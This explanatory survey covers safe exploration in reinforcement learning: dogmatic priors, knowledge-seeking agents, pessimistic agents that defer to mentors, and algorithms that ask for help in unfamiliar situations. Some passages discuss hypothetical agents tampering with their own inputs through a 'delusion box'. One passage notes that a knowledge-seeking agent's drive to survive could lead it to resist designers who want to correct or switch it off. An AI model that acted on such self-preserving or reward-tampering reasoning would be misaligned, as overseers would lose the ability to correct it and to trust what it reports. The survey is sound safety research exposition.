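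AIXI, the theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, can stop exploring in the same way, so the theorem that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything doesn't apply to it. But this doesn't make AIXI safe. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or heads into them.

### The dogmatic prior

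The dependence on the prior can be extreme. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that for any computable policy, however foolish, there is a prior that makes a Bayes-optimal agent follow that policy for as long as the agent expects it to earn more than a tiny amount ε. This *dogmatic prior* still gives every computable environment a positive probability, so it doesn't rule any of them out.

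1. Start with an ordinary prior over all computable environments. Then construct a "hell" environment that behaves just as this prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it.
2. Combine the two, with a probability of 1/(1 + ε) for the hell environment and ε/(1 + ε) for the ordinary prior.
3. While the agent follows the policy, both predict exactly the same observations, so no evidence can change these probabilities.
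4. Departing from the policy is worth 0 in the hell environment and at most 1 under the ordinary prior, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε) overall. This is less than ε, and the agent expects more than ε from the policy.

With ε at 0.05, the agent gives the hell environment a probability of about 95%, so any departure from the policy is worth at most 0.048. If the policy is to stay in the hall, the agent earns 0.6 per step and never looks through the window, because looking is also a departure. If the policy is to enter the room at once, the agent enters even when it thinks the room is 90% likely to be sealed. Entering is then worth 0.1, which is more than the agent expects from any other action, because it believes the others would probably lead to a hell that does not actually exist.

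The agent's predictions about its own policy become accurate with experience, but it never tests its beliefs about other policies. When the agent has to predict a sequence of ones and zeros, a dogmatic prior can keep it following a policy that is right only a third of the time, although random guessing would be right half the time.

The objection that nobody would choose such a prior is hard to make precise. AIXI normally gives more weight to environments that a short program can describe, and the dogmatic prior corresponds to an odd programming language in which the hell environment has a very short program. The paper accepts that such languages are unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One possible test is whether the language can run programs from an ordinary language with little extra code. The dogmatic language passes, since with ε at 0.05 it needs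 only about five extra bits. One could also require that the ordinary language run the dogmatic language's programs with little extra code, but a dogmatic language for a simple policy passes that test too, because it takes little code to describe. Both tests also require someone to choose the ordinary language used for comparison.

The problem disappears if the designer can rule out permanent hells. In environments where every state remains reachable, a Bayes-optimal agent that becomes ever more far-sighted is strongly asymptotically optimal. This result again assumes that no mistake is final, so it doesn't help in environments with traps.

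Milder forms of the same problem can arise without a contrived prior. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) describes an agent that can take a safe action for a steady reward or give up some reward to find out which of two environments it is in. If the agent judges each action by a value near the bottom of the range it considers plausible, it may always take the safe action. Because that action reveals nothing, the agent's beliefs never change, which the paper calls a "self-confirming trap".

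A prior that underestimates danger has the opposite effect. In the experiment by Aryal and colleagues with a possible loss of 1,000, such a prior made catastrophes far more common. With the correct prior, the Bayesian agent did exactly as well in the risky worlds as an agent that prepared for the worst case. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was 0.4, compared with 39.6 for the worst-case agent. The Bayesian agent was simpler than a Bayes-optimal one because it chose the machine with the best expected payout on the next pull, without counting what it would learn. With the correct prior, it had a catastrophe in 4% of runs, compared with 7.5% for posterior sampling with the same prior.

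### Small probabilities of enormous losses

A Bayes-optimal agent multiplies each loss by its probability, so a large enough loss can determine its choices however unlikely it is. Suppose that rewards are at most 1 and the agent gives probability q to a future in which it receives −L on every step. Ebtekar and Cohen calculate that its value is then at most 1 − (L + 1)q. If L is a million, a probability of two in a million brings the value down to about −1, even if the agent receives the maximum reward in every other possible future.

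If an agent considers every computable environment, then for any event that has never happened, its prior includes an environment that gives a reward of −L forever once that event happens. The simpler the event is to describe, the more probable this environment is. If L is large enough, the agent will avoid being the first to cause any event with a short description. Ebtekar and Cohen use this effect to make an agent cautious about novelty, in a design where a mentor takes over when the agent's expected value is too low. They acknowledge that the agent will also avoid some harmless actions, because it doesn't distinguish good novelties from bad ones.

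An agent with nobody to take over for it must still act. Staying in the hall for the millionth time is also an event with a short description, so it too carries some probability of disaster. The agent must compare several tiny probabilities without evidence about any of them, so its choice depends on its prior.

Limiting rewards to a range from 0 to 1 doesn't solve this. If the designer rescales the door example so that the sealed room gives 0 instead of −30 and the good room still gives 1, the hall gives about 0.987. The agent's decisions stay the same because the differences between rewards stay in proportion. To make the agent less sensitive to unlikely dangers, the designer would have to set a less severe reward for the worst outcome relative to the others, and the agent would then also take greater risks with likely dangers.

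### Priors that no agent can learn

Even with a sensible prior, the best available policy may be poor. Kosoy calls a prior *learnable* if some algorithm's regret, averaged over the prior, shrinks to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. A typical prior that includes traps isn't learnable.

The hall without a window is an example. With p at one half, an agent that knew what was behind the door would earn 0.8 on average, since it would enter the good room and stay out of the sealed one. An agent that doesn't know can do no better than stay in the hall and earn 0.6, so its average regret is 0.2 at any discount factor. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore stays in the hall and never learns what is behind the door.

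Adding the window makes the prior learnable, although the trap remains. The average regret is then 0.08 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.008 at 0.99. Kosoy observes that people often learn by studying a danger from a safe position until they know enough. But deciding whether a given prior allows such learning is *NP-hard*, which means that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Finding a Bayes-optimal policy is also NP-hard as the numbers of states and hypotheses grow.

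Bayes-optimal exploration is hard to compute because an agent could reach so many different beliefs. With ten gambling machines and 100 pulls, there are about 5 × 10²¹ possible records of wins and losses, and each leads to a different belief. Bandit problems have a shortcut, the *Gittins index*, which lets the agent evaluate each machine separately. Environments with several states generally have no such shortcut, so in practice agents have to approximate.

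### Approximating the Bayes-optimal agent

Guez and colleagues approximate the Bayes-optimal policy with simulations. Before each real action, their algorithm, BAMCP, repeats the following steps as often as time allows.

1. It draws one model at random from the current posterior.
2. It simulates a possible future in that model. At each point it chooses an action by a rule like UCB1, which favours actions that have done well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely simulated.
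3. When the simulation reaches a history that is new to it, a simple default policy plays out the rest.
4. It adds the total reward to a running average for each history and action along the way.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average. Guez and colleagues prove that this choice approaches the Bayes-optimal one as the number of simulations grows.

Posterior sampling also draws models at random, but an agent using it never looks through the window. BAMCP can estimate the value of looking because it keeps a separate average for each history, and the history doesn't identify which model was drawn. When p is one half, about half the simulated agents that enter at once find the sealed room, so the average for entering approaches 0.5. Those that look first can respond to what they see, so their average approaches 0.72. BAMCP also shows that optimism can be useful in a dangerous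 environment if it stays inside the planner, where simulated agents can enter the sealed room thousands of times without harm.

In a standard maze test, BAMCP collected an average reward of 965, compared with 818 for the next best algorithm. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) extends BAMCP to problems in which the agent must accept a penalty to see its reward.

A limited number of simulations can miss rare dangers. Guez and colleagues used at most 10,000 per decision. If the agent gives a disastrous model a probability of one in a million, the chance that any of 10,000 simulations will draw it is only about 1%. The agent would usually act as if the disaster were impossible, even if the loss were large enough to make a Bayes-optimal agent stay away.

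A method that needs less computation is to merge all the models into one average model and plan as if beliefs would never change. *EUBRL* (2025) does this repeatedly, updating the average as data come in. In the average model of the hall, the door leads to the good room with probability p, so the agent takes the risk into account. But looking has no value in this model because it can't change the plan, so the agent needs another incentive to look, such as a bonus for reducing its uncertainty.

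More recent work trains neural networks to do most of the calculation in advance. In *VariBASed*, de Vries, He and colleagues (2026) train a network on many environments drawn from a generator. The network learns to summarise the agent's history as a belief and to suggest actions, which a planner improves by simulating many futures in parallel. They tested the method on finding the maximum of an unknown function and on a small grid with uncertain rewards. With more simulated planning, it learned from less data and in less time than earlier methods.

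The designer of such an agent doesn't have to write down a prior, because the distribution of training environments serves as one. If 1% of the training environments contain a fatal door, the agent learns to treat unfamiliar doors as if about 1% of them were fatal. If none do, it has no reason to check whether a door is dangerous before entering.

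## Agents that seek only information

A *knowledge-seeking agent* places no value on reward and aims only to find out which environment it is in. A Bayes-optimal agent, by contrast, explores only if what it learns could lead to more reward. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed a knowledge-seeking agent that needs no teacher and tries to explore its whole world optimally. Such an agent doesn't have to choose between exploring and exploiting, because exploring is its entire task. It also has a reason to stay alive, because it can't learn anything more once it has destroyed itself.

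### The information-gain formula

The agent starts with a probability w(ν) for each hypothesis ν about its environment, and an observation changes this to w′(ν). The agent of Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, measures what it has learned by the *relative entropy*, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between its new and old beliefs:

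information gain = sum over ν of w′(ν) · log₂( w′(ν) / w(ν) )

The information gain is in bits if the logarithm is base 2, and it is zero if the observation leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged. As Cohen and colleagues point out, the agent can't predict which way its beliefs will move, because if it could, it would have moved them already. But it can predict that they will move, so it averages the gain over all possible observations and follows the policy with the highest expected total.

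Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the agent considers both equally likely. If the first toss is heads, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The gain is

0.9 · log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.53 bits

Tails would bring the same gain, so before the first toss the agent expects to gain 0.53 bits. It expects only 0.21 bits from the second toss. However often it tosses the coin, it can't expect to learn more than 1 bit in total, because it started with two equally likely hypotheses.

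If a gambling machine's payout probability could be anything between 0 and 1, the first pull has an expected information gain of 0.28 bits, and a pull after 100 others has about 0.007. The gain after 100 pulls hardly depends on how often the machine pays. Given one machine that pays on 60% of pulls and another that pays on 20%, a knowledge-seeking agent therefore divides its pulls about equally. In 10,000 pulls, it pulls the worse machine about 5,000 times, whereas UCB1 would pull it at most about 465 times on average.

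### Information and noise

Orseau's 2011 agent used a simpler measure than relative entropy, seeking observations to which it had assigned a low probability. This works in deterministic environments, where an observation is hard to predict only if the agent is unsure which hypothesis is true. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, explain that in environments involving chance, noise can also make an observation hard to predict. The average surprise of a coin toss, measured in bits, is the sum of the part due to the agent's uncertainty about the hypotheses and the part due to noise.

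| Coin | Surprise | Noise | Information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown coin, first toss | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Unknown coin, second toss | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Coin that the agent knows to be fair | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

After one toss of the unknown coin, an agent that seeks surprise prefers the fair coin and keeps tossing it forever. In Muehlhauser's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau said the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever for the same reason. The relative-entropy version has no reason to toss the fair coin, because all its remaining hypotheses make the same prediction about it, so no toss can favour one over another.

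Aslanides and colleagues compared these agents in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid, where one square, the dispenser, gave a reward 75% of the time. They averaged the results over 50 runs. In one version, the agents knew everything except the dispenser's location. Once they found it, they could predict everything except its random rewards. The surprise-seeking agents stayed there, while the information-seeking agent had nothing left to learn and wandered at random, so it explored slightly more of the grid.

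When the agents also had to learn the layout, the information-seeking agent explored much more than the others. In one run it found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had discovered over 90% of the maze by step 440.

### Does it avoid fatal states?

Orseau and colleagues proved that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. In the interview, Orseau describes such a trap as a place where every observation is the same whatever the agent does. An agent that aimed only to make correct predictions might enter the trap, because everything there is predictable. A knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to, because it would learn nothing there.

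This idea of a trap is narrower than permanently low reward, and the protection depends on how much the agent could still learn elsewhere. In the door example, the only unknown is which room lies behind the door. If both rooms are equally likely, looking through the window and entering each give the agent exactly 1 bit of information, so it has no preference between them. If it looks first and sees the sealed room, it has nothing left to learn, so it has no reason to stay out. If it then chose at random among its three actions, as the agent in the maze did, it would have a 96% chance of entering within eight steps.

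The agent behaves more sensibly if the hall also contains the unknown coin. A patient agent can then expect the following amounts of information, assuming there is nothing else to learn in either room.

| Plan | Without the coin | With the coin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enter at once | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Look, then stay in the hall | 1 bit | Nearly 2 bits |
| Stay without looking | 0 bits | Nearly 1 bit |

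With the coin in the hall, the agent prefers the window to the door. But each toss leaves less to learn, and once the agent has seen four more heads than tails, it can expect to learn only about 0.002 more bits from the coin. It would then enter the sealed room if there were a second unknown coin inside, even though it could never leave and would receive a reward of 0 forever. Confinement, injury and low reward don't affect the agent's choice if it can go on learning.

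The same reasoning applies to risks of destruction. Suppose an untried action has a 1% chance of being fatal and is otherwise harmless, and trying it would reveal which. The expected gain is 0.08 bits, and the expected loss is 1% of everything else the agent could still learn. With 100 bits left to learn, the loss is 1 bit, so the agent does not try the action. The loss shrinks as the agent learns, and with 5 bits left it is only 0.05 bits, so trying the action is better than never trying it. A patient agent would learn the other 5 bits first and then try it, because with nothing else left to learn, it would lose nothing by being destroyed.

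### Self-deception and mortality

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Mark Ring and Orseau study what such agents would do if they could tamper with their own inputs or programs. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it chooses. An agent that maximises reward would use the box to show itself the maximum reward. If it expects a reward of 0.6 per step without the box, it will start using the box by the time it is 71% sure that the box exists. Agents that pursue a fixed goal or try to predict their observations would use the box too.

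The optimal knowledge-seeking agent would not keep using the delusion box, because it would see only what it had written itself. Orseau told Muehlhauser that knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal that an agent can't fake in this way. However, Ring and Orseau's arguments are about the earlier, surprise-seeking agent, and they distinguish these arguments from rigorous proofs. That agent would ignore the box but could still spend its life watching random noise, which Orseau accepts is arguably self-delusion too.

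Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's program, so that the agent can die. Under some simplifying conditions, an optimal reward-maximising agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to keep its program intact, and it needs nothing else from the world. A knowledge-seeking agent has to protect its program too, but it also has to keep learning about the world. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make this agent "somewhat more timorous" without stopping it from exploring.

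A companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), introduces the *Simpleton Gambit*, in which an agent is offered an extremely high reward if it changes itself so that it can never again do anything except some default action. Alignment Forum's *Simpleton Gambit* notes that an agent that maximises utility would accept. A knowledge-seeking agent would not accept for a reward, but by the same reasoning it would accept for more new information than it could ever find for itself, because it protects its ability to act only as a means of learning.

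### BayesExp and Inq

An agent that ignores reward is of little use for getting a job done, but one that maximises expected reward may stop exploring too soon. In experiments by Aslanides and colleagues, an approximation of the Bayes-optimal agent effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In a larger maze, it settled for a poor dispenser without finding a better one.

BayesExp combines seeking information with seeking reward. At each decision point, it calculates how much information the best exploring policy is expected to gain. If this is above a threshold, the agent follows that policy for a fixed period, long enough to cover nearly all the weight of its future rewards. Otherwise it acts to maximise expected reward. The threshold falls towards zero over time. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, Lattimore and Hutter (2014) showed that carefully combining a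 Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring one limits how many steps an agent spends performing badly, even in the worst case.

Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, has no threshold. It explores with a probability that rises with the amount it expects to learn. Because some discoveries take several steps, it considers "expeditions" of every length m. On each step, the probability that it takes the next action of a particular m-step expedition is

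the smaller of 1 / (m²(m + 1)) and η × expected information gain

where η is a constant that the designer chooses. For a one-step expedition the limit is 1/2, and for a two-step expedition it is 1/12. Inq doesn't commit itself to finishing an expedition, so it has to choose the same one again on every step. The chance of doing this for a whole two-step expedition is at most 1 in 144, and for a three-step one at most 1 in 46,656. Cohen and colleagues accept that this looks inefficient, but an agent that had to complete every long expedition would keep suffering large losses of reward.

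An agent could more simply explore at random at a shrinking rate, but it can then miss rare opportunities. Suppose it explores with probability 1/t at step t, and something is visible only on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. On average, the agent will explore on only two of those steps in its entire life. Cohen and colleagues say that information-based strategies are among the few known methods for learning in environments of any kind.

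Inq explores less and less because its total information gain can't, on average, exceed the *entropy* of its prior, which measures how uncertain the agent is at the start. A list of 100 equally likely hypotheses has an entropy of 6.6 bits, so an agent can expect to take at most 66 actions that each have an expected gain of 0.1 bits or more. An infinite list of hypotheses can have infinite entropy, and then there is no such limit. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by making an environment's prior probability fall slightly faster than usual as its complexity increases.

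This limit does not protect the agent from the untried door. Suppose it has looked through the window and seen the sealed room, but still gives a one-in-a-million chance that the view is false and the room is good. Entering would then yield about 0.00002 bits of information. BayesExp enters once its threshold has fallen far enough. If there is nothing else to learn and η is 1, Inq has at least a 1 in 47,000 chance of entering on each step, and at least a 99% chance of having entered after 220,000 steps. The agent can still gain this information until it goes in, so its exploration fades only after the dangerous experiment is over. Both agents therefore try everything, and the theorem about destruction or incapacitation applies to them.

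Cohen and colleagues tested Inq against BayesExp and posterior sampling on grids of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 squares. Each grid had one dispenser that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. They used a discount factor of 0.99, set η to 1, and averaged the results over 50 simulations. The agents all planned six steps ahead, using 600 simulated futures for each decision.

On the small grid, the three agents did about equally well. On the large one, Inq and BayesExp did similarly well, and both beat posterior sampling. Cohen and colleagues think this is because the posterior-sampling agent often drew a model in which the dispenser was more than six steps away. It then found no reward within reach and moved at random, whereas the other two always had an incentive to move toward squares they hadn't visited.

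These results show that seeking information can be an efficient way to find reward, but these grids had no fatal squares, unlike the one where Inq and BayesExp fell into traps.

### Is curiosity a safer goal than reward?

Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for an artificial general intelligence, because it keeps interacting with the real world instead of deceiving itself. This is an advantage over an agent that would fake its reward instead of doing its job. A knowledge-seeking agent also doesn't need the designer to write a reward function, which the designer could get wrong.

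An agent that does exactly what its designer specified can still be dangerous if the specification covers only learning. If a robot doesn't know how much weight a bridge can bear, overloading the bridge is a good experiment, as long as the robot stands clear. A reward function can include a penalty for destroying bridges, but a pure knowledge seeker values the collapse only for the information it provides.

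The same motive to survive that keeps the agent away from a cliff could also lead it to resist its designers, at least while it still has much to learn. Ring and Orseau note that to keep choosing its actions intelligently, the agent must prevent its environment from modifying it. Its designers are part of that environment, and they may want to correct the agent or switch it off.

An agent could instead value only information that matters for reward. *Exploration Potential* (2016) proposes a measure of the agent's uncertainty about the value of policies that might be optimal. A coin that has no effect on reward would not add to this measure, so the agent would have no reason to toss it. The bridge might also be safe, if its strength made no difference to the agent's task. But the paper proves that an agent learns to act optimally if and only if its exploration potential falls to zero. An agent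 that had to achieve this in every computable environment would still have to try everything.

Another option is to give the agent both goals. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) uses a single score, expected free energy, with one term for preferred outcomes and another for information gain. A simple version adds a bonus for each bit of information to the normalised value of a plan, and this solves part of the problem in the hall. Looking and entering still bring the same information, but looking leads to more reward on average, so the agent looks.

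Without a window, however, the bonus can make the agent less safe. If both rooms are equally likely, staying is worth 0.6 and entering is worth 0.5, so an agent that maximizes only reward stays. Entering also brings 1 bit of information, so a bonus of more than 0.1 per bit makes the agent enter, despite a 50% chance of being trapped forever.

In the online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, the paper's co-author concluded more bluntly, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." The co-author advised having a person or another trusted entity explore on the agent's behalf. Expected information gain can then help decide when the agent should ask.

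## General pessimism and asking for help

An agent that leaves exploration to a trusted person needs a rule for when to act alone and when to let that person take over. Several researchers have proposed such rules and proved results about how well the resulting agents perform.

Agents without help have done badly where mistakes are permanent. In tests by Shaik and Venkataraman, the agents that got stuck included some designed to avoid danger by learning a way back to the starting point, limiting the risk of harm or undoing their actions. A learned way back worked while the agent could still turn round easily, but was useless once the trap's pull was stronger than the agent.

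### Planning for the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that is pessimistic about everything, including reward. A pessimistic safety constraint needs a separate measure of harm, but this agent needs only its reward and its models. It goes through the models from the most probable down, until the ones it has collected account for more than a share β of its belief. It then judges each policy by the worst of these models and follows the policy with the best worst case:

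choose the π that maximises min over ν in M_β of V(π, ν)

Here M_β is the set of collected models. Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent directly inspired this rule, which replaces that agent's "max over ν" with "min over ν".

Suppose β is 0.95 and the agent in the hall considers the good room and the sealed room equally likely, so its set contains both models. In the worst case, entering is worth 0, looking through the window 0.54, and staying 0.6. The pessimist therefore stays in the hall forever. Like the optimist, it never looks through the window, but its reason is that it plans as if the room were sealed.

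The agent's caution also depends on β. If the model in which the room is good has a probability of 0.97, that model alone exceeds the 95% share. The agent then ignores the possibility that the room is sealed and walks in, with a 3% chance of being trapped.

Raising β removes such risks but makes the agent more timid. Cohen and Hutter mention 2003 experiments in which Gaskett found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Without help, a pessimistic agent never tries a good option unless it is already nearly sure of the outcome.

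### When the pessimist asks

Cohen and Hutter therefore give the agent a mentor who can choose an action on its behalf. The agent doesn't know the mentor's policy, so it keeps a probability for each policy the mentor might have. On each step, it uses the following rule to decide whether to ask the mentor.

1. It draws one model of the environment and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs.
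2. It works out how much the mentor would earn if both were true.
3. It compares this with its own worst-case value plus a random positive number, for instance one drawn evenly from between 0 and 2.
4. If the mentor's figure is higher, or if its own worst-case value is 0, the mentor chooses the action.

Suppose the agent in the hall knows that its mentor would look through the window and enter only if the room is good. Half the time, the agent draws the model with the good room, in which the mentor earns 0.9, or 0.3 more than the agent's own 0.6. The random number is below 0.3 on 15% of draws. The agent therefore asks on 7.5% of steps and has about a 90% chance of having asked within 30 steps. Once the mentor has looked and both can see the good room, the agent has no reason to stay out. If the good room had a probability of only 1%, the agent would still ask about once in 670 steps.

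Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually reaches at least the mentor's, while the probability of asking falls to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between *heads*, with a reward of 1, and *tails*, with a reward of 0.5. The agent ends up choosing *heads* more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

It is unclear whether a pessimistic agent would outperform a person at a complicated task. As a rough guide, Cohen and Hutter ask how often people fail to use a pattern that their own observations make 99% likely to be real. They think this happens "very often", and that a 99% pessimist could use such patterns.

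### Respecting precedent

The agent's safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. If β is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent will never cause such an event unless the mentor has already done so. The designer doesn't need to list these events, or even know about them, but a program must be able to recognise each one within the computing limits that apply to the agent's models.

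The proof is a mirror image of the one for the Try Everything lemma.

1. Take any event that hasn't happened, such as the agent opening a certain valve. One of the agent's models matches the true environment until someone opens the valve, and then gives a reward of 0 forever.
2. Until then, this model and the true one make the same predictions. No evidence can separate them, so the probability of the gloomy model remains a fixed fraction c of the probability of the true one.
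3. If β is high enough, the gloomy model is always in the agent's set. Opening the valve then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent does something else, or asks the mentor if every option is worth 0.

The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/(c·w), where w is the prior probability of the true environment. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999. The mentor can lower the required β by acting alone at first, so that the agent gives the true environment a high probability before taking over. Events with longer descriptions have a smaller c, so protecting against them requires more pessimism.

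This agent is an idealisation. Nobody can compute its beliefs except in very simple cases, and the theorems do not specify how long the agent takes to match the mentor.

Ebtekar and Cohen simplified the design and obtained a rate. Their agent is wary of novelty because it allows for rewards as low as −L, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. A mentor takes over for one step whenever the agent's expected value drops to −1 or below. The agent also hands over for longer periods at random times. It can have several mentors.

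In the version they analyse, such a period begins at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, these periods take up about 19% of the agent's time around the millionth step, 3% around the billionth and 0.5% around the trillionth. Over the first T steps, the agent does about as well as its best mentor would from the same position, except on a number of steps that grows slightly faster than T^(2/3). Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent's own policy never causes an event with a short description before a mentor has caused it.

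The safety comes from a large L, but a large L also delays a useful performance guarantee. The bound includes the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). When L is 99, this term alone exceeds the largest possible loss until about 200 trillion steps.

### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee to show what an agent can achieve if it gives up on asymptotic optimality. Mentee is closely related to Inq, which explores when it expects to learn a lot, but Mentee lets a mentor act when Inq would explore. It calculates how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy from watching the mentor for various numbers of steps. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. The rest of the time, it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs.

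As with Inq, there is only a finite amount to learn, so the probability that Mentee defers falls to zero. By then its predictions about the mentor's policy are accurate, so Mentee would switch if that policy were better than its own. Its value therefore eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

Cohen and colleagues compared Mentee with Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling on a 10-by-10 grid. The grid was like the one they had used to test Inq, but it had traps that gave a reward of −30 on every step forever. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and the reward dispensers were at least five moves from the start. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random.

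Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the three other agents, which fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, because it could return to a dispenser after the mentor had led it there. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. Tests with other random seeds gave similar results.

The mentor knew exactly what the other agents lacked, so the test is little evidence of how well Mentee learns in general. It does show that a mentor can be useful without being good at the task. The severe penalty probably helped too. Mentee began with a 25% probability that any unknown square was a trap, and traps gave −30 per step, so it had a strong reason not to step there alone. If the traps had given 0, like an empty square, an agent that had not yet found a dispenser would have risked little by trying unknown squares.

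### Delegating actions that may be traps

Kosoy studied agents that can *delegate*, that is, let an adviser take the next action and watch what happens. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has a finite list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both how the environment works and how the adviser behaves.

In every state, the adviser must never take an action that lowers what the agent can achieve in the long run, and it must take a best action with a probability above some minimum ε. An adviser can meet both conditions and still perform poorly. For example, in a bandit problem, where no action is a trap, it could choose machines at random.

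Kosoy's algorithm combines this with posterior sampling. Before taking an action that the sampled policy recommends, the agent checks whether the adviser might take it under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. If so, the action can't be a trap, and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates. The agent permanently drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

This works in the hall even without a window, as long as the adviser knows what is behind the door. Suppose the adviser enters 10% of the time if the room is good and never if it is sealed. Since one of the agent's two hypotheses rules out entering, the agent delegates whenever it wants to go in. If both hypotheses start out equally likely and η is 1%, the agent drops the hypothesis that the room is good once the adviser has stayed in the hall for 44 delegations. If the room is good, the adviser has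 a 99% chance of entering within 44 delegations.

As the agent becomes more far-sighted, its normalised regret falls at least in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)^(1/4). Ignoring constants, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999999 makes the agent look 10,000 times as far ahead, cuts its regret bound to a tenth, and makes it delegate ten times as many times in total. Regret here is measured against the best possible policy, not against the adviser, and includes the reward that the agent loses by entering a trap. The regret bound also rises with the number of hypotheses, by a factor of about 2.8 each time that number doubles.

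### Asking in unfamiliar situations

An agent in the real world may never see exactly the same situation twice, so assuming a finite list of states is a severe restriction. Plaut and colleagues removed this restriction in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Their agent sees a situation, described by a list of numbers, and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. It never observes how risky its actions were, because in reality an agent sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

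They first show that if the agent asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero, its probability of causing a catastrophe approaches 1 in the worst case, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

The proof divides the range of situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one reveals nothing about the other sections. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks for help 1,000 times. It knows the right action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess adds at most a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe, and half that on average. But the agent guesses wrong about 450,000 times, so its chance of surviving is about 1 in 75,000.

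Plaut and colleagues escape this result by making two assumptions. The more important one is *local generalisation*, which means that the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a in situation x, m(x) is the mentor's action there, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two situations. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, treating the larger spot as the mentor would treat the smaller one adds at most one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe.

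The negative result holds even with local generalisation, so the mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Such a class isn't enough without local generalisation either. A policy such as "brake if the obstacle is closer than some fixed distance" belongs to a simple class of this kind, as long as the situations are not too concentrated in one place. A class that allows a separate, unrelated choice in every tiny section does not qualify.

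The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning rule, which predicts the mentor's action and improves as the agent asks the mentor for help at random times. But if the current situation is too far from every situation in which the mentor has recommended the predicted action, the agent asks before it acts. The learning rule keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each mistake. As the planned number of steps grows, the difference between the agent's total risk of catastrophe and the mentor's shrinks to zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks.

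### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent could meet this standard by staying in the hall forever, if its mentor also stayed there. In their follow-up on irreversible environments, Plaut and colleagues also require the agent to earn about as much reward as the mentor. They measure regret from the start, so an agent that enters a trap keeps losing reward relative to the mentor.

Their proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

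1. They start with an algorithm that learns the right action after every step. They turn it into one that asks at random and learns only from the answers.
2. They add the rule of asking in unfamiliar situations. This produces an algorithm that avoids catastrophe.
3. They show that the same algorithm, without any changes, also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, even where mistakes are permanent.

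The last step is surprising, because avoiding catastrophe in one environment doesn't ensure high reward there. But the agent never sees the risks, so the same behavior has to satisfy the guarantee under every pattern of risk that fits the assumptions. Plaut and colleagues choose patterns in which an action's risk depends on where it leads. An agent that is safe under all of them must reach much the same states as its mentor and earn much the same reward.

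Ignoring constants, the number of questions in T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

| Dimensions | Questions in a million steps | In a billion steps | In a trillion steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10% of steps | 3% | 1% |
| 10 | 53% of steps | 39% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% of steps | 90% | 87% |

The rate falls so slowly in many dimensions because the agent must have asked about a situation close to each one it meets, and the number of neighbourhoods grows exponentially with n. A robot that acts ten times a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours. Its mentor would have to answer about one question per second in two dimensions and about five per second in ten dimensions.

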